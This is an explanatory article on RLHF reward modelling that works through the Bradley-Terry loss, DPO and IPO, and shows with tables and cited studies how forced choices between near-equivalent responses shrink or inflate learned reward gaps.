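# What happens when reward training forces a choice between near-equivalent responses

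## How comparisons become a reward, and what a forced choice leaves out

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgements of which responses are better. Developers use it for qualities that are hard to check with a program, such as whether an explanation is clear. A judge, who may be a person or another AI model, compares two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. A second network learns from many thousands of these judgements to score responses, and the language model then learns to write responses that score well. Often the judge cannot tell which response is better because the two are about equally good, but many labelling schemes require a choice anyway. Developers train on these forced choices along with the rest, and what the model learns from them depends on how the judges made them.

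### From a verdict to a score

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how crowdworkers produced the comparisons in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Workers chatted with a model about any task they liked. At each turn they saw two possible replies and picked the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from there. For a separate harmlessness set, workers tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one. Each pick yields one training example, which consists of the conversation so far (the prompt), the chosen response and the rejected response.

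These examples train a network called the reward model. It usually starts as a copy of the language model, with one small layer added on top that outputs a single score for a whole response. The data show which response won but contain no scores, so training needs an assumption about how scores relate to wins.

The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of his course on RLHF, builds it up from the idea that every item has a positive strength. An item's chance of beating another is its own strength divided by the sum of the two, so an item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. Now write each strength as the exponential of a score r, which may be any number, positive or negative. For two responses A and B this gives

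P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the two scores matters. This is the reward gap, and adding 100 to both scores leaves it as it was. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, who used the same model to train simulated robots and players of Atari games, compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points between two players likewise gives the chance that one beats the other.

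Training then looks for scores that make the judges' actual verdicts as probable as possible. In practice it minimises the average, over all comparisons, of

loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

which is small when the reward model already gave the named winner a good chance and large when it did not.

| Reward gap in favour of the named winner | Predicted chance that it wins | Loss |
|---|---|---|
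| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |

Each training step pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down, and the size of the push is one minus the predicted chance that the winner would be chosen. When the two scores are equal, the push is a half, and when the winner's score is 3 higher, it is about a twentieth. The loss doesn't include how sure the judge was, so a response chosen with little preference counts the same as one that was clearly better to the judge.

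Once the reward model is trained, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model (called the "policy" in this role) so that its responses score higher on the reward model. The algorithm also penalizes the policy for drifting from the starting model, and a constant β sets the weight of that penalty.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known formula for the policy that best trades a given reward against the drift penalty. This policy's probability for each response is the starting policy's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. They solved the formula for the reward, which gives every policy π an implicit reward for a response A: β log(π(A) / π₀(A)), where π₀ is the starting policy, plus a term that is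 the same for all responses to a prompt. The shared term is hard to compute, but it cancels in the Bradley-Terry model, which uses only the difference between two rewards. They could therefore put the implicit reward into the loss above and train the policy on it directly. Training on a verdict with DPO raises the probability of the winner relative to that of the loser, whether or not the judge had a reason for the choice.

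### A pair with no clear winner

One person in the HH-RLHF data asked for help with an outdoor running routine to get in shape. One reply was "What kind of running are you interested in?" The other was "Sure, what kind of program are you looking for?" The crowdworker chose the first. Both replies ask for more detail, and neither offers a routine yet.

*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) quotes this pair as a probable tie, based on a measurement from *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same comparisons in different random orders. For each pair, they averaged the ten reward gaps and called the result the preference strength. This pair's preference strength was 0.0027 in favour of the chosen reply, with a standard deviation of 0.22 across the ten models.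 Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.0027 gives the chosen reply a 50.07% chance of winning.

This estimate comes from models that had learned from the labels in question, not from a person giving a second opinion. Wang and colleagues did test the measure as a whole by having GPT-4 relabel held-out comparisons. GPT-4 agreed with the original label for 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest preference strength, but for only 54.4% of pairs with a strength near zero, which is little better than chance.

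Anthropic's interface let workers show how strongly they preferred a reply, and the instructions told them to press one of the middle buttons, the small A or the small B, when two replies were equally helpful or unhelpful. Bai and colleagues kept only comparisons in which the worker had expressed more than the weakest available preference. The running pair is still in the dataset, so if the rule held, the worker who judged it reported something stronger than a toss-up. Perhaps the worker had a real reason (the chosen reply does at least mention running), or perhaps the worker pressed a button further out without much thought. We can't tell, because the dataset records only which reply was chosen.

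Pairs like this are common, so labellers who have no way to record a tie will often face one. When Wang and colleagues sorted the training data by preference strength, the pairs between the 20th and 40th percentiles had strengths around zero. Reward models trained only on those pairs predicted held-out verdicts correctly about half the time, no better than guessing. People also often disagree about which response is better, and Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers in only about 63% of cases. Not all of that disagreement comes from ties, since carelessness and differences of taste also cause it.

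### What can happen to a tied pair

An invented pair of answers is easier to reason about than the running example. A user asks how long to boil an egg for a runny yolk. The short answer says to leave the egg in boiling water for six minutes, then cool it at once. The long answer gives the same time and advice in three times as many words, with a friendly opening and a last sentence that repeats the time. Suppose the extra words neither help nor annoy, so careful judges with all the time they want find the two answers equally good.

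The egg pair can then meet with any of four treatments on its way into training:

- The judge has to name a winner and picks either answer with equal chance. This is a coin-flip label.
- The judge has to name a winner and follows a habit that favours some surface feature, for instance that the longer answer looks more thorough. This is a leaning tie-break.
- The judge may call the answers equal, and the pair enters the data as a recorded tie.
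- The judge or the developer removes the pair, and the reward model never sees it.

In early experiments by Christiano and colleagues, judges watched two video clips, each one to two seconds long, and could prefer one, call them equally good, or say that they could not compare them. A preference put all of the label's weight on the preferred clip, and "equally good" split it evenly between the two. The researchers left out of the database any pair that a judge could not compare.

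Language-model training mostly settled on a narrower format. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares a five-point scale that has a tie in the middle with the eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work, which has no midpoint and so forces raters to favor one response. Anthropic, like others, reduced the ratings to a winner and a loser before training. For HH-RLHF, raters therefore had to choose one response, and the weakest preferences were removed afterwards. Tie buttons are still used elsewhere, including on Arena, a public site where visitors compare models.

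When the judge must choose, the label on a tied pair is either random or reflects a consistent preference, and the difference matters. Liu and colleagues assume that labellers without a tie option choose at random between tied responses, but they offer no observations of labellers to support this. Their analysis replaces the Bradley-Terry model with an extension by Rao and Kupper that gives ties their own probability. A slide in Lambert's *Lecture 8* illustrates how easily the choice could follow a consistent preference instead. Two answers both name Paris, one in a single word and the other with a date and a mention of the Eiffel Tower, and the imaginary annotator prefers the longer one. The annotator could be rewarding useful detail or just length.

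A dataset that records only winners doesn't show why each response won. If a judge picks the longer of two equally good answers, the entry is the same whether the judge chose at random or favors length. If longer responses win 60% of all comparisons, judges may be breaking ties by length, or longer responses may simply be better more often. Telling these apart would require counting the tied pairs alone, but a forced choice doesn't record which pairs were tied. Collecting more judgments on the same pair would reveal random choices, because the winner would keep changing, but it wouldn't distinguish a habit the judges share from a well-founded preference they share.

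### Equal, incomparable, or on a par

The egg answers have no clear winner because they are equally good. There are two other possible explanations when a judge hesitates, and philosophers have worked out how to distinguish them. Ruth Chang gives a test in *Hard Choices*. You taste a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie, and neither tastes better to you. Someone then adds enough whipped cream to the pie that you definitely like it better than the plain slice. If the plain pie and the sorbet were equally tasty, the improved pie would have to taste better than the sorbet. But you may reasonably find that neither tastes better even now, in which case the plain pie and the sorbet were never equal.

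This is the small-improvement test. It rules out equality but leaves two other possibilities. One is incomparability, which on Chang's definition means that no relation of better, worse, equal or anything else of that kind holds between the two with respect to what matters in the choice. The other is parity, which Chang (2002) proposes in *The possibility of parity* as a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. Two things are on a par when they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equal. They are typically very different in kind but close in overall value, like the tart sorbet and the warm pie.

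Not everyone accepts that hard cases need a fourth relation. One objection is that the sorbet is better, worse or equal, and the taster just doesn't know which. Chang answers that a taster has authority over what tastes better to her at the moment, so ignorance is a poor explanation, at least in cases like this one. Another objection is that "tastier" is vague, with no sharp line between better and not better. In a later essay, Chang grants that the small-improvement test alone is compatible with vagueness, and says that defending parity requires separate arguments against the vagueness explanation. The test is useful for labelling whichever side is right, because it distinguishes exact equality from the other reasons a judge might find no winner.

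It carries over to responses without much trouble. Add to the short answer about the egg a useful hint, say an extra half minute for an egg straight from the fridge, and a judge who had found the answers equal should now prefer the short one. Another pair that Liu and colleagues quote might well behave differently. Someone asks about the meaning and themes of *Oliver Twist*. One reply lists several interpretations, and the other is a loose reflection on poverty and family life. The ten reward models gave this pair a mean gap of 0.0, even closer to zero than the running pair. But the replies are not alike in the way that the two questions about running are. A judge who cannot decide between them might remain undecided after someone tidied up a clumsy sentence in one, which would show that they were not equal. (A reader may also find the list plainly better, and then it is the reward models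 that are mistaken.)

Chang says that flipping a coin is a rational way to choose between equal options. On her theory, as *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) summarises it, arbitrary selection is never intrinsically permissible between options on a par. For incomparable options, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) point out in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that the usual way of collecting preferences doesn't let people say that they cannot choose. Someone forced to choose may pick at random, and may reverse the choice when shown the same two options again. These choices then look irrational in the training data, although the only problem was the set of permitted answers. The Bradley-Terry model cannot correct this, because it gives each response a single score and so can only represent one response as better or both as equal.

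## What coin-flip labels do to reward gaps when data are plentiful

Suppose a thousand judges compare the two egg answers. Each must name a winner and each flips a fair coin, so about 500 labels favour the long answer and 500 the short one. Write d for the reward gap, here the long answer's score minus the short one's. A label for the long answer costs −log σ(d) and a label for the short one costs −log σ(−d), so the average loss on this pair is

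L(d) = −½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d)

The slope of this curve is σ(d) − ½, which is negative when d is below zero and positive when d is above zero. The loss therefore has a single minimum, at a gap of zero, where the reward model gives each answer an even chance of being preferred.

A reward model that starts with a gap of 2 in favour of the long answer predicts that the long answer will win 88% of the time. When the coin favours the long answer, training widens the gap with a push of only 0.12, because the model already gave that result a probability of 0.88. When the coin favours the short answer, training narrows the gap with a push of 0.88. The two results are equally common, so the average push is (0.88 − 0.12) / 2 = 0.38 toward zero. At a gap of 0.5 the average push is 0.12, and it shrinks to zero as the gap closes.

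This averaging needs many labels. With n labels on one pair, the best-fitting gap is the logarithm of the ratio of wins to losses. For a fair coin, it typically differs from zero by about 2/√n, which is 0.2 for 100 labels and 0.06 for 1,000. Few datasets have that many labels on the same pair, but many different tied pairs can have the same effect if the network scores them by the same features. If longer answers win half of all tied pairs, for example, those pairs create no net push towards rewarding length. If each pair has only one label and the network can memorise every label, the labels don't average out, and the same loss can produce overconfidence.

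DPO's implicit reward is measured relative to the starting policy, so a gap of zero means that the ratio between the two answers' probabilities is the same as it was at the start, not that the answers are equally likely. If the starting policy was four times as likely to write the long egg answer as the short one, coin-flip labels pull the ratio back toward four to one. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) derive this result in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* and describe it as a form of regularisation, meaning that tied pairs keep the policy near its starting point.

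They also trained translation models with and without tied pairs. For each Chinese sentence, they sampled 32 English translations and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic metric of translation quality. The best and worst translations made a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores made a tied pair. In each tied pair, the translation with the very slightly higher score was labeled the winner. With β = 0.1, adding tied pairs to training cut the average reward gap on new clear pairs from 8.2 to 2.4. On new tied pairs, the average gap was close to zero either way, but the standard deviation fell from 13.2 to 4.8. The model trained without ties often assigned a probability of almost 1 to one translation being better, even when the two were about equally good.

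This experiment is only an approximate test of coin-flip labels, because tiny score differences determined the winners. The gaps did move in the expected direction. The gaps on clear pairs also shrank, which the loss on a single pair can't explain. One network has to fit all the pairs, so what it learns from the ties changes its scores for other responses.

### Judges who miss small differences

Exactly equal responses are the simplest case. More often one response is slightly better, and judges sometimes notice the difference and sometimes miss it. Rao and Kupper designed their 1967 extension of the Bradley-Terry model for this situation. They reasoned that a judge may be unable to detect a small difference, so the model should include a threshold below which the judge declares a tie.

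In their model, the judge perceives the true gap Δ between A and B plus some random noise. If the perceived difference favours A by more than log θ, the judge picks A. If it favours B by more than log θ, the judge picks B, and anything in between is a tie. This gives

P(A wins) = σ(Δ − log θ) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + θ exp(r(B)))

P(B wins) = σ(−Δ − log θ)

P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins)

The parameter θ is at least 1 and sets how readily judges call a tie. When θ = 1, there are no ties and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. Two equal responses tie with probability (θ − 1) / (θ + 1). Chen and colleagues assumed that equal responses tie half the time, which gives θ = 3. *Reward Lightning* (2026), which trains a reward model for generated video, sets θ to 5, so two thirds of equal pairs tie.

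### How much the gap shrinks

Liu and colleagues asked what happens when judges behave as Rao and Kupper describe, but the labelling scheme has no tie option and the developer fits the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Since they assume fair coin flips on ties, response A wins a forced choice with probability

q = P(A wins) + ½ P(tie)

By the same calculation as for the egg answers, the slope of the average loss is now σ(d) − q, so the best-fitting gap gives A a predicted win probability of q (their Theorem 4.2).

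Their Theorem 4.3 turns it into a formula for the gap. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the exponential of the learned gap equals A's odds of winning, q / (1 − q). Putting in the Rao-Kupper probabilities and writing s for exp(Δ), these odds come to

q / (1 − q) = s × (1 + θ² + 2θs) / (2θ + (1 + θ²)s)

and taking logarithms gives

learned gap = Δ + log[(1 + θ² + 2θs) / (2θ + (1 + θ²)s)]

Liu and colleagues call the second term the bias. If the responses are equal, s is 1, the fraction is 1 and the bias is zero. If A is better, s is above 1 and the fraction falls below 1, because 1 + θ² is larger than 2θ whenever θ is above 1. The bias is then negative, so the learned gap is smaller than the true one. As the true gap grows, the fraction approaches 2θ / (1 + θ²), so the gap never shrinks by more than log((1 + θ²) / (2θ)), which is 0.51 when θ = 3.

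| True gap (θ = 3) | Judge would call a tie | A wins a forced choice | Learned gap | Share of gap lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 | none |
| 0.5 | 48% | 59% | 0.38 | 25% |
| 1 | 42% | 68% | 0.77 | 23% |
| 3 | 11% | 93% | 2.54 | 15% |
| 5 | 2% | 99% | 4.50 | 10% |

Coin-flip labels shrink small reward gaps by a larger proportion because more of the labels for those pairs are coin flips. In expectation, this makes the fitted reward model underconfident, meaning it gives the better response a lower chance of winning than the true gap implies. If forced ties cause overconfidence, they must do so through some other mechanism.

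The size of the effect depends heavily on θ, and θ = 3 is a convention rather than a measurement. Old data on typewriter ribbons suggest the effect can be small. Thirty secretaries compared five brands in pairs on a seven-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, and they chose the middle in 43 of 300 comparisons. In *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data*, Agresti (1992) fitted a model of the Rao-Kupper type to these answers and estimated a threshold of 0.37, which corresponds to a θ of about 1.45, and a gap of 1.94 between the best and worst ribbons. If the secretaries had flipped coins instead of declaring no preference, a Bradley-Terry fit to that pair would have given a gap of about 1.89. Comparing two long chatbot replies is presumably harder than comparing ribbons, but how much harder would have to be measured.

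### Whether a smaller gap is a wrong gap

The learned gap is biased as an estimate of the reward in the Rao-Kupper model, but it predicts forced choices correctly. With θ = 3 and a true gap of 1, judges who have to choose will name A 68% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model with a gap of 0.77 predicts that rate, while the same model with a gap of 1 would predict 73%, which is too high. The smaller gap is therefore the right one for a developer who wants to predict forced choices.

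The two responses also stay in the correct order, since A wins more than half of the forced choices exactly when A is better. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that order is enough when a developer samples several responses and keeps the one with the highest score, because any reward that ranks them correctly will pick the same one. Reinforcement learning with a drift penalty also depends on the size of the gap, because the best policy multiplies the starting odds between two responses by exp(gap/β). With β = 0.5, a gap of 1 multiplies A's odds by 7.4, while a gap of 0.77 multiplies them by only 4.6, so the policy moves less toward the better response than it would with the true reward. Lowering β would roughly compensate for this at small gaps but overcorrect at large ones, which shrank by a smaller proportion.

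The claim about order needs a qualification when a prompt has more than two responses, because Theorem 4.2 may not hold exactly for every pair at once. Suppose three responses have true scores of 3, 2 and 0. With θ = 3, the formula gives learned gaps of 0.77 between the first and second, 1.61 between the second and third, and 2.54 between the first and third. No set of scores can produce all three gaps, since 0.77 and 1.61 add up to 2.38, not 2.54. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that Bradley-Terry training then finds the scores that come closest to fitting every pair, with each pair weighted by how often it is compared in the data. If judges compare all three pairs equally often, the resulting gaps are about 0.80, 1.66 and 2.45, which are all still too small but keep the responses in the right order.

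If judges compare some pairs of responses more often than others, the reward model can rank the responses in the wrong order. Suppose A is truly 3 points better than C, and B is 2.9 points better than C. Judges compare B with C directly, and the reward model learns a gap of 2.44. They never compare A with C directly, but link them through two intermediate responses, with a true gap of 1 point at each of the three steps. The reward model learns 0.77 for each step, which puts A only 2.30 above C and therefore below B. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) proves a general result of this kind for game ratings. When every pair meets equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks players by their average win rate, which gives the true order if better players do better against every opponent. With arbitrary matchmaking, the ranking can be wrong. Datasets with only two responses per prompt avoid the problem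 within each prompt.

### Correcting for the coins

Because the learned gap always rises with the true one, each learned gap corresponds to exactly one true gap. Liu and colleagues use this to correct for the coin flips without collecting new labels. If θ = 3 and the learned gap is 0.77, solving the formula for the true gap gives 1. The bias is therefore −0.23, which they subtract from the learned gap to recover the true one.

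Liu and colleagues apply the correction during training rather than afterwards. At each step, their algorithm takes the reward model's current gap, solves for the corresponding true gap, subtracts the bias and puts the result into the Bradley-Terry loss. As they describe it, the subtraction has the wrong sign. The bias is negative, so subtracting it increases the gap used in the loss, and training stops widening the model's gap too early. With a true gap of 1 and θ = 3, the procedure settles at 0.58, further from the truth than the uncorrected 0.77. To recover the true gap, the loss would have to shrink the model's gap by as much as coin flips would, then compare the result with the labels. They liken their method to a version of DPO that requires a minimum margin between winner and loser. That comparison fits the opposite sign, so the error may be only in the write-up.

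Even after correcting the sign, a developer still has to supply θ. The developer can't estimate it from forced verdicts on separate pairs, because A winning 68% of the verdicts fits a gap of 0.77 with θ = 1 as well as it fits a gap of 1 with θ = 3.

The correction also depends on the coins being fair, so that each response gets half of the tied verdicts. *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks* (García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana, 2017) discusses experiments in which people compare two stimuli, such as two lines, and must guess when they can't tell them apart. The guesses often favour the first stimulus or the second. If a labelling interface shuffles the order of the responses, a habit like that still splits the tied verdicts evenly, and the formula holds. Shuffling doesn't cancel out a habit of picking the longer response.

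Undecided judges may not guess at random. Agresti derives the Bradley-Terry and Rao-Kupper models from the same perceived difference, which is the true gap plus noise. A judge allowed three answers reports a tie when the size of this difference is below a threshold, while a judge allowed only two reports which side of zero it falls on. For a true gap of 1 and θ = 3, the second judge favours A in 62% of the cases that would otherwise have been ties, compared with 50% for a coin flip. This raises A's share of forced choices from 68% to 73%. The Bradley-Terry model then learns the full gap of 1, because the judge used weak evidence that a coin flip ignores.

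There is some evidence that people follow faint impressions rather than guess. *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making* tested models of both behaviours on clockwise-or-anticlockwise judgements, using 19 groups of data that showed a clear decision bias. A model with a single cut-off and no guessing fitted better than one with a zone of guessing in 18 of the 19 groups, and in all 19 when the zone had to be symmetrical. Those were quick perceptual judgements, and people reading two chatbot replies may behave differently. But if labellers do follow faint impressions, the correction would introduce an error. With θ = 3, it would turn a correctly learned gap of 1 into 1.29.

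## How one arbitrary label per pair can produce overconfident gaps

The coin flips on the egg answers cancelled out because a thousand judges labelled the same pair, but most preference datasets have only one label per pair. Suppose a single judge compares the two egg answers and picks the long one by coin flip. The loss on this pair is then −log σ(d), where d is the long answer's reward minus the other's. This loss has no minimum, because it keeps falling as d grows.

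Coin-flip labels shrink gaps in expectation, but training on a single label keeps widening the gap on its own pair if the network can do so without worsening its fit to other pairs. The widening slows as the prediction nears certainty, because the gradient shrinks. With small training steps, the gap grows roughly as the logarithm of training time, so training ten times as long adds about 2.3. The training loss keeps improving while the prediction gets worse. At a gap of 3, the average loss on new coin-flip labels would be 1.55, more than twice the 0.69 of a model that predicts an even chance.

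### Gaps without a limit

In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) give an example with three responses whose true scores are 1, 0 and 0. Judges compare the first response with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. The third response has a 27% chance of winning that comparison, and if it does, the best-fitting scores put it infinitely far above the first. They prove that for any dataset of more than 500 comparisons, there is a problem of this kind in which the loss on fresh labels has at least a 9% chance of exceeding the best achievable loss by more than any fixed amount.

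An infinite gap between two equally good responses is harmful because it can misrank one of them against a third. Suppose A and B are equally good and C is 1 point better than both. Many comparisons have fixed C's lead over A, but B has been compared only with A, in a single comparison that B won by coin flip. The best-fitting scores then put B above C as well as A, so a policy trained on them will prefer B to C, even though C is better.

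Zhu and colleagues also looked for the effect in neural networks. They took the prompts and replies from HH-RLHF, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth, and trained smaller reward models on the labels it produced. The loss on new comparisons began to rise after one or two passes through the data. They attribute this to the randomness of the labels, though they say bias in the labels may also contribute.

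Unbounded gaps also disable the drift penalty, as Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) showed in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. An infinite gap makes the multiplier exp(gap/β) on the starting odds infinite for any β, so the policy never produces the losing response. In their example, people prefer one response 80% of the time. With only a few labels, that response may well have won every comparison, and the data then look as if everybody prefers it, as they always do for a pair with one label.

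In one experiment, DPO was trained on three responses with one label per pair: a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c. It put all of its probability on a at every penalty strength tested. If the three responses were equally good and each label were a coin flip, the labels would still produce a consistent ranking like this three-quarters of the time, because only two of the eight possible sets of labels form a cycle. In each of those cases, DPO would put all of its probability on one response even though the other two were just as good.

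Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), trains the policy to raise the log odds of winner against loser by a finite amount, 1/(2β), from their starting value. With β = 1 this multiplies the odds by 1.6, and with β = 0.1 by 148. Opposite labels on the same pair still cancel, because the best fit to a target and its negative is zero. IPO therefore limits the gap, but when a pair has only one label, a label chosen by coin flip sets the same target as one for a clear win. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues add that a separate reward model gives some protection that DPO lacks, because in practice training leaves the reward model's gaps well short of infinity.

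Finer labels alone do not remove the problem. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fit reward models to graded verdicts such as "slightly better" and "significantly better", and learn from the data how large a gap each grade stands for. They prove that this training also has unbounded solutions if the network can place every training example in its correct grade and nothing penalises large scores.

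### Features that predict coin flips by luck

A network can also overfit without fitting each pair separately, by learning a surface feature that happens to correlate with winning. If exactly one response in each of 100 tied pairs has a bulleted list, and the labels are fair coin flips, the response with the list wins 50 times on average. But there is a 5.7% chance that it wins at least 60 times or at most 40. A network can pick up many features, and of 1,000 such features that vary independently, about 57 will split the labels 60/40 or more unevenly.

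Fitting a 60/40 split on its own gives the feature a weight of log(60/40) = 0.405, which predicts a 60% chance of winning for any response that has it. A reward model that summed the 57 weights would give a new tied pair a gap of about 3 in one direction or the other, even though none of the 57 features matters. Fitting all the features together would change the weights but would not fix this. With 1,000 independent features and only 100 pairs, some combination of weights matches every coin-flip label, and the loss again keeps falling as the weights grow.

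More data removes chance correlations quickly. With 1,000 tied pairs, the chance of a 60/40 split is below one in a billion, and with 10,000 such a split practically never occurs. A typical feature gets a weight of about 0.02 with 10,000 pairs, compared with 0.2 with 100. More data would not remove the effect of a habit that judges share. The size of a chance weight depends on the number of tied pairs in which the two responses differ in the feature, not on the size of the dataset. Length differs in nearly every pair, but a very large dataset may contain only a hundred pairs in which just one reply is in verse, or just one opens by quoting the question, so rare features can still get weights by chance.

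Near-ties also weaken the theoretical guarantees for learned rewards. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper bound on the true reward lost by always picking the response with the highest learned score. Without any assumption about ties, the bound grows with the cube root of the reward model's squared error. If the best response almost always wins clearly, the bound grows at close to the rate of the squared error itself, because small errors in the scores can change which response ranks first only when the responses are nearly tied. Ignoring constants, a squared error of 0.001 then gives a bound of about 0.001 instead of 0.1. These are upper limits, so they do not prove that near-ties make the loss large, and picking either of two exactly equal responses loses no reward.

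### Larger updates for pairs that look different

Some arbitrary labels change the reward model more than others. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) splits the size of a training update into two factors. One is the prediction error, which is one minus the probability the model gave to the winner. The other is the distance between the two responses' representations. A response's representation is the list of numbers h that the network computes before its last layer turns them into a score.

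The last layer shows how this works. It computes the score as r = w·h + b, where w is a list of weights and b a constant, so the reward gap is w·(h(winner) − h(loser)). A training step with learning rate η changes the weights by

η × (1 − σ(gap)) × (h(winner) − h(loser))

The size of this change is proportional to the distance between the two representations. The pair's own gap then moves by η × (1 − σ(gap)) × distance², so doubling the distance at the same prediction error quadruples the movement. For the rest of the network, Xie and colleagues prove only an upper limit that grows with distance, and the proof assumes that the network responds smoothly. In their measurements, pairs that were further apart got systematically larger updates than closer pairs with nearly the same prediction error.

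Xie and colleagues are concerned with pairs in which one response is really better. A correct program and a copy with one fatal error lie close together, so training does little to separate them, while a refusal and a willing answer to the same harmful request lie far apart. They did not study ties, but the same arithmetic applies. If two equally good egg answers differ in only a few words, they lie close together, and choosing the winner by coin flip hardly changes the model. A terse answer and a chatty one are likely to lie further apart, so a coin flip between them changes it more. The change follows whatever separates the two answers, so it also raises or lowers the scores of other responses that differ in the same way. Fair flips push the model equally often in both directions, but larger pushes take more labels to average out.

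Xie and colleagues propose a remedy called NormBT, which divides each pair's loss by the distance between its responses and multiplies it by a running average of such distances. In models built on a small Gemma model and trained on 80,000 comparisons, NormBT raised accuracy on the reasoning pairs of RewardBench, a test set for reward models, from 75.4% to 80.7%, and average accuracy from 72.3% to 73.6%. Among tied pairs, it reduces the effect of arbitrary labels when the responses look different but increases it when they are near-copies. Xie and colleagues justify the extra weight by arguing that close pairs in well-curated data are often hard cases with a clear human preference. In a dataset full of forced choices between near-copies, much of that weight would go to arbitrary labels.

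### Gaps on pairs without a clear winner

Measuring how large the gaps on ties get in practice requires pairs that several people have judged. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) used two such datasets in *Diverging Preferences*. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each pair and could call it a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated each response from 1 to 5, so equal ratings count as a tie. Zhang and colleagues trained some reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on one majority label per pair and others on every annotator's label separately, then tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. They also tested a larger public model from Skywork on MultiPref.

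The table gives the average chance of winning that each model assigned to the response it scored higher. The minimum is 50%, which a model would get if it scored both responses equally in every pair.

| Reward model | Annotators agreed on a winner | Most annotators called a tie |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, majority labels | 79% | 66% |
| MultiPref, every label | 67% | 58% |
| HelpSteer2, majority labels | 75% | 67% |
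| HelpSteer2, every label | 72% | 63% |
| Skywork 27B, tested on MultiPref | 84% | 76% |

All five models were less confident about ties than about clear pairs, but none came close to an even split on ties. The Skywork model's 76% corresponds to a gap of about 1.2. Using every label made the models less confident about all pairs and only slightly better at distinguishing ties from clear pairs. On MultiPref, it cut the gap corresponding to average confidence on ties from about 0.66 to 0.32, but the gap for clear pairs also fell, from about 1.3 to 0.7.

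The overconfidence was worse on pairs that divided the annotators than on ties. On HelpSteer2, Zhang and colleagues also trained a model to predict the ratings. Its average gap was 1.57 on clear pairs, 0.86 on ties and 1.22 on divided pairs. Most of these disagreements came from taste or vague prompts rather than mistakes, and annotators often differed on how much detail they preferred. If judges would split evenly between two responses, a single label depends on who happened to do the judging, so for the reward model it is as arbitrary as a coin flip, even if each judge had a firm opinion.

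AI judges also pick a winner between tied responses when they could declare a tie. Zhang and colleagues gave a language model a standard judging prompt that allows ties, and it still picked a winner for 43% of the ties in MultiPref and 52% of those in HelpSteer2. A dataset labelled this way can contain arbitrary winners.

These numbers establish that reward models often have sizeable gaps on ties, but they don't establish the cause. A pair that most annotators called a tie may still have a slightly better response, so the right gap isn't always zero. Judges' shared habits could also produce the gaps. Gaps on ties can also arise without any ties in the training data. Chen and colleagues' translation models had their widest spread of gaps on new ties when they were trained only on clear pairs. When each pair has only one label, training can keep widening the gaps whether the labels reflect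 clear preferences or coin flips.

The Ties part of *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a harder successor to RewardBench, has 102 prompts with several equally correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The benchmark score combines two requirements. The reward model must score every correct answer higher than every incorrect one, and the margin between correct and incorrect answers must be larger than the spread among the correct ones. Suppose a model gives the seven rainbow colours scores ranging from 3.5 to 5, and gives "brown" a 3. It meets the first requirement but fails the second, because the margin is 0.5 and the spread is 1.5. A policy trained on these scores would gain more reward by switching from the lowest-scoring rainbow colour to the highest than by switching from "brown" to the lowest-scoring rainbow colour.

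In Malik and colleagues' 2025 comparison, the strongest models had Ties scores from 67 to 91 out of 100. The model with the best overall average, an 8-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork, scored 81. Training data made a large difference for some base models. A reward model they trained from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 62 with one preference dataset, 56 with another and 88 with both combined. One trained from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a base model of similar size, scored 56 and 58 with the individual datasets and only 61 with both.

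Small models do much worse. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), baseline reward models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters scored 5.5 and 6.1. The Gemma model that Xie and colleagues trained scored 11.2 with the ordinary loss and 14.8 with NormBT. Scores this low probably come more from ranking wrong answers above right ones than from arbitrary preferences among right ones, but the combined score doesn't separate the two. Judges that pick a single best answer are also hard to compare, because they produce no margins. *VERA* (2026), which trains such judges, warns that their results on Ties are not comparable with the published ones.

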